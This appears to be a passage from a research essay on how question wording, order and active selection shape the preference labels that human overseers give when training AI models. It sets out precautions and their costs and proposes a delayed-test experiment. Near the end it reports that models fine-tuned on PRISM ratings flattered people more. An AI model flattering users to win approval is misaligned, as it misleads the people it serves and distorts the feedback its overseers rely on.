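| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" In the alternative wordings, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the van to random places, they tried a question meant to focus people on the expected final score. It didn't clearly do that, but it significantly moved answers towards the decision criterion. So a developer can't assume that a new wording will have only the intended effect.

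Algorithms usually learned the game's scoring better from the influenced answers, but they learned it worse when people were trained to count the points scored so far and stayed in the same game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their approach as changing how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. In the game, this is true largely by design. The researchers assigned points that the training didn't change, taught them to everyone, and excluded people who failed checks of understanding and attention (33 of 60 in the experiment on wording).

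Some evidence suggests that people can follow a criterion without adopting it. Participants trained to count points so far rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 on a scale where 7 meant "always agreed", yet their answers moved strongly towards it. The rule also gave people answers where they would otherwise have had none. Out of 500 comparisons, these participants answered "can't tell" 3 times, compared with 27 times for the untrained group.

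Nobody has assigned points to honesty and kindness. If a developer trains overseers to judge only whether a reply is true, their labels will probably become more consistent. The overseers might keep their own values and apply the developer's rule at work, or they might come to care less about kindness. In the context-shift model, the claim that the reward function stays fixed assumes that training changes c but not d. To check this, the developer would have to ask the overseers again weeks later, using an ordinary question and without reminding them of the rule.

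### What each precaution detects and costs

| Design | What it can detect | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised or reversed orders | Whether earlier scenarios or screen position change answers | Enough people in each order | Which order, if any, gives the right answer |
| Delayed repeats | Wavering, and shifts that fade | Extra labels and return visits | Shifts that last |
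| A "no preference" option | Indifference or the lack of a view | Fewer usable comparisons | Which of the two it is |
| Practice items | Learning to use the scale, by comparing early and late answers | A few minutes per person | Values that people form during practice |
| Ordinary cases mixed with extreme ones | Drifting standards, if similar ordinary cases recur | Labels on questions the learner could already predict | Shifts that affect only conflicts between values |

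Randomising the order of the scenarios is the easiest precaution, as long as the developer records the order each person saw. If the developer suspects that a particular scenario, such as the con man, causes an order effect, it will learn more by putting that scenario first for half the overseers and last for the rest. It would need about 75 people in each order to reliably detect an effect as large as the 23-point drop in the organ-donation study.

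Repeating 5% of the items is also inexpensive, adding $250 to a $5,000 project in an example from Ghafouri and colleagues. Their most thorough design roughly doubles the cost. It has the same people re-rate 20% to 30% of the items after one or two weeks and adds tests of wording, order and interpretation. They estimate that an expert could write 1,000 pairs of equivalent wordings in perhaps two to four hours, which seems optimistic because it is debatable whether some of their own pairs are equivalent. A developer with a limited budget would do better to use delayed repeats for conflicts between values, since people rarely change their answers to clear cases.

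A "no preference" button should let overseers say why they chose it. An overseer may think two replies are equally good, dislike both or have no opinion, and the developer should respond differently to each. Ghafouri and colleagues advise against penalising people for using such options. Some overseers will still use the button to avoid hard questions, so the developer should check whether its use rises during a shift.

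Feedback during practice can teach overseers the developer's own opinion. Feedback is reasonable on how to use the scale or on a reply that contains a factual error. But if overseers get feedback on whether honesty should outweigh kindness, their later labels would measure obedience to the developer. Even without feedback, a practice scenario can set a precedent, so different overseers should practise on different scenarios.

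Mixing in ordinary cases helps keep the range of scenarios steady. Li, Mire and their team did something similar by giving everyone the same two examples for the ends of their harm scale: a question about the weather in Seattle and a request for help trafficking children. This makes it less likely that one person's 60 means something very different from another's. But this design can't show whether a milder top example would have made everybody stricter.

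### An experiment that would bear on the main question

Researchers could randomly assign first-time overseers to four groups. One group would get questions chosen by active selection, and another would get randomly chosen questions. The other two groups would judge identical scenarios, with one group seeing the extreme ones first and the other seeing the ordinary ones first. All four groups would then judge the same new cases, chosen in advance, and judge them again several weeks later.

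The results would be easier to interpret if half the people in each group took only the later test, because answering the first one could fix their opinions. The test should include clear cases and conflicts between values, and should ask for both direct choices and separate scores. Each person in the active group also needs a partner who gets exactly the same questions, regardless of how the partner answers. Any difference between the partners' later answers would then come from adapting the questions to one person's answers, not from the scenarios selected.

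Group averages could still hide an effect if active selection pushed some overseers towards honesty and others towards kindness. The researchers should randomise the first story too, so that half of each group starts with the con man and half with the frightened patient. If active selection amplifies early answers, the two halves' later answers should differ more under active questioning than under random questioning.

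All three views predict that the groups will agree on clear cases. They differ about conflicts between values.

| Stage | If questions reveal values | If questions construct values | If questions complete values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | Groups agree, apart from passing biases | Groups differ according to what they saw | Groups differ on conflicts they had not settled |
| Weeks later | Groups agree in every format | Differences fade or persist as precedents, and answers still depend on the format | Differences persist in every format among people who thought the conflict through |
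| After everyone has considered all the scenarios | Groups still agree | Answers shift again with the latest context | People keep their decisions or revise them for reasons they can apply to new cases |

A lasting difference between groups, in more than one format, would be strong evidence against the view that questioning only reveals values. A defender of that view could reply that one group had learned more from its scenarios. The final stage tests this by showing everyone all the scenarios. If the groups then converged, learning would be a good explanation. The experiment would be worse at separating construction from completion, because an arbitrary precedent can also last for weeks and people can give sincere reasons for it.

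To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% on a single question, the study would need about 390 people in each group, or 1,560 in four groups. Paying them £12 an hour for two one-hour sessions would cost about £37,000. The partners and the later-only groups would add to this cost, but combining several test questions would reduce the number of people needed.

Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Hoeffler and Ariely assigned people to hard or easy choices between noises, then gave everyone the same new choices on the same day. Yoon and Fong followed the effects of random prices for weeks and delayed some people's first bids, which is the main safeguard needed here. The GATE study compared people whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had written about their preferences, but it tested them only minutes later. None of these experiments combined different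 ways of selecting moral questions with a delayed test. Keswani and colleagues compared actively selected questions with random ones, but only on simulated people.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that a long delay is practical. They brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to talk to new models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred models fine-tuned on the old PRISM ratings to one without that training, so those ratings still partly predicted what people liked. But a model adapted to each person's own ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's together. The original ratings may have contained few stable individual preferences, or about 45 ratings per person may have been too few to learn from. The fine-tuned models also flattered people more, which may explain some of their appeal. All the participants had answered the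 same kind of questions two years earlier, so the study can't show whether other questions would have left them with different preferences.
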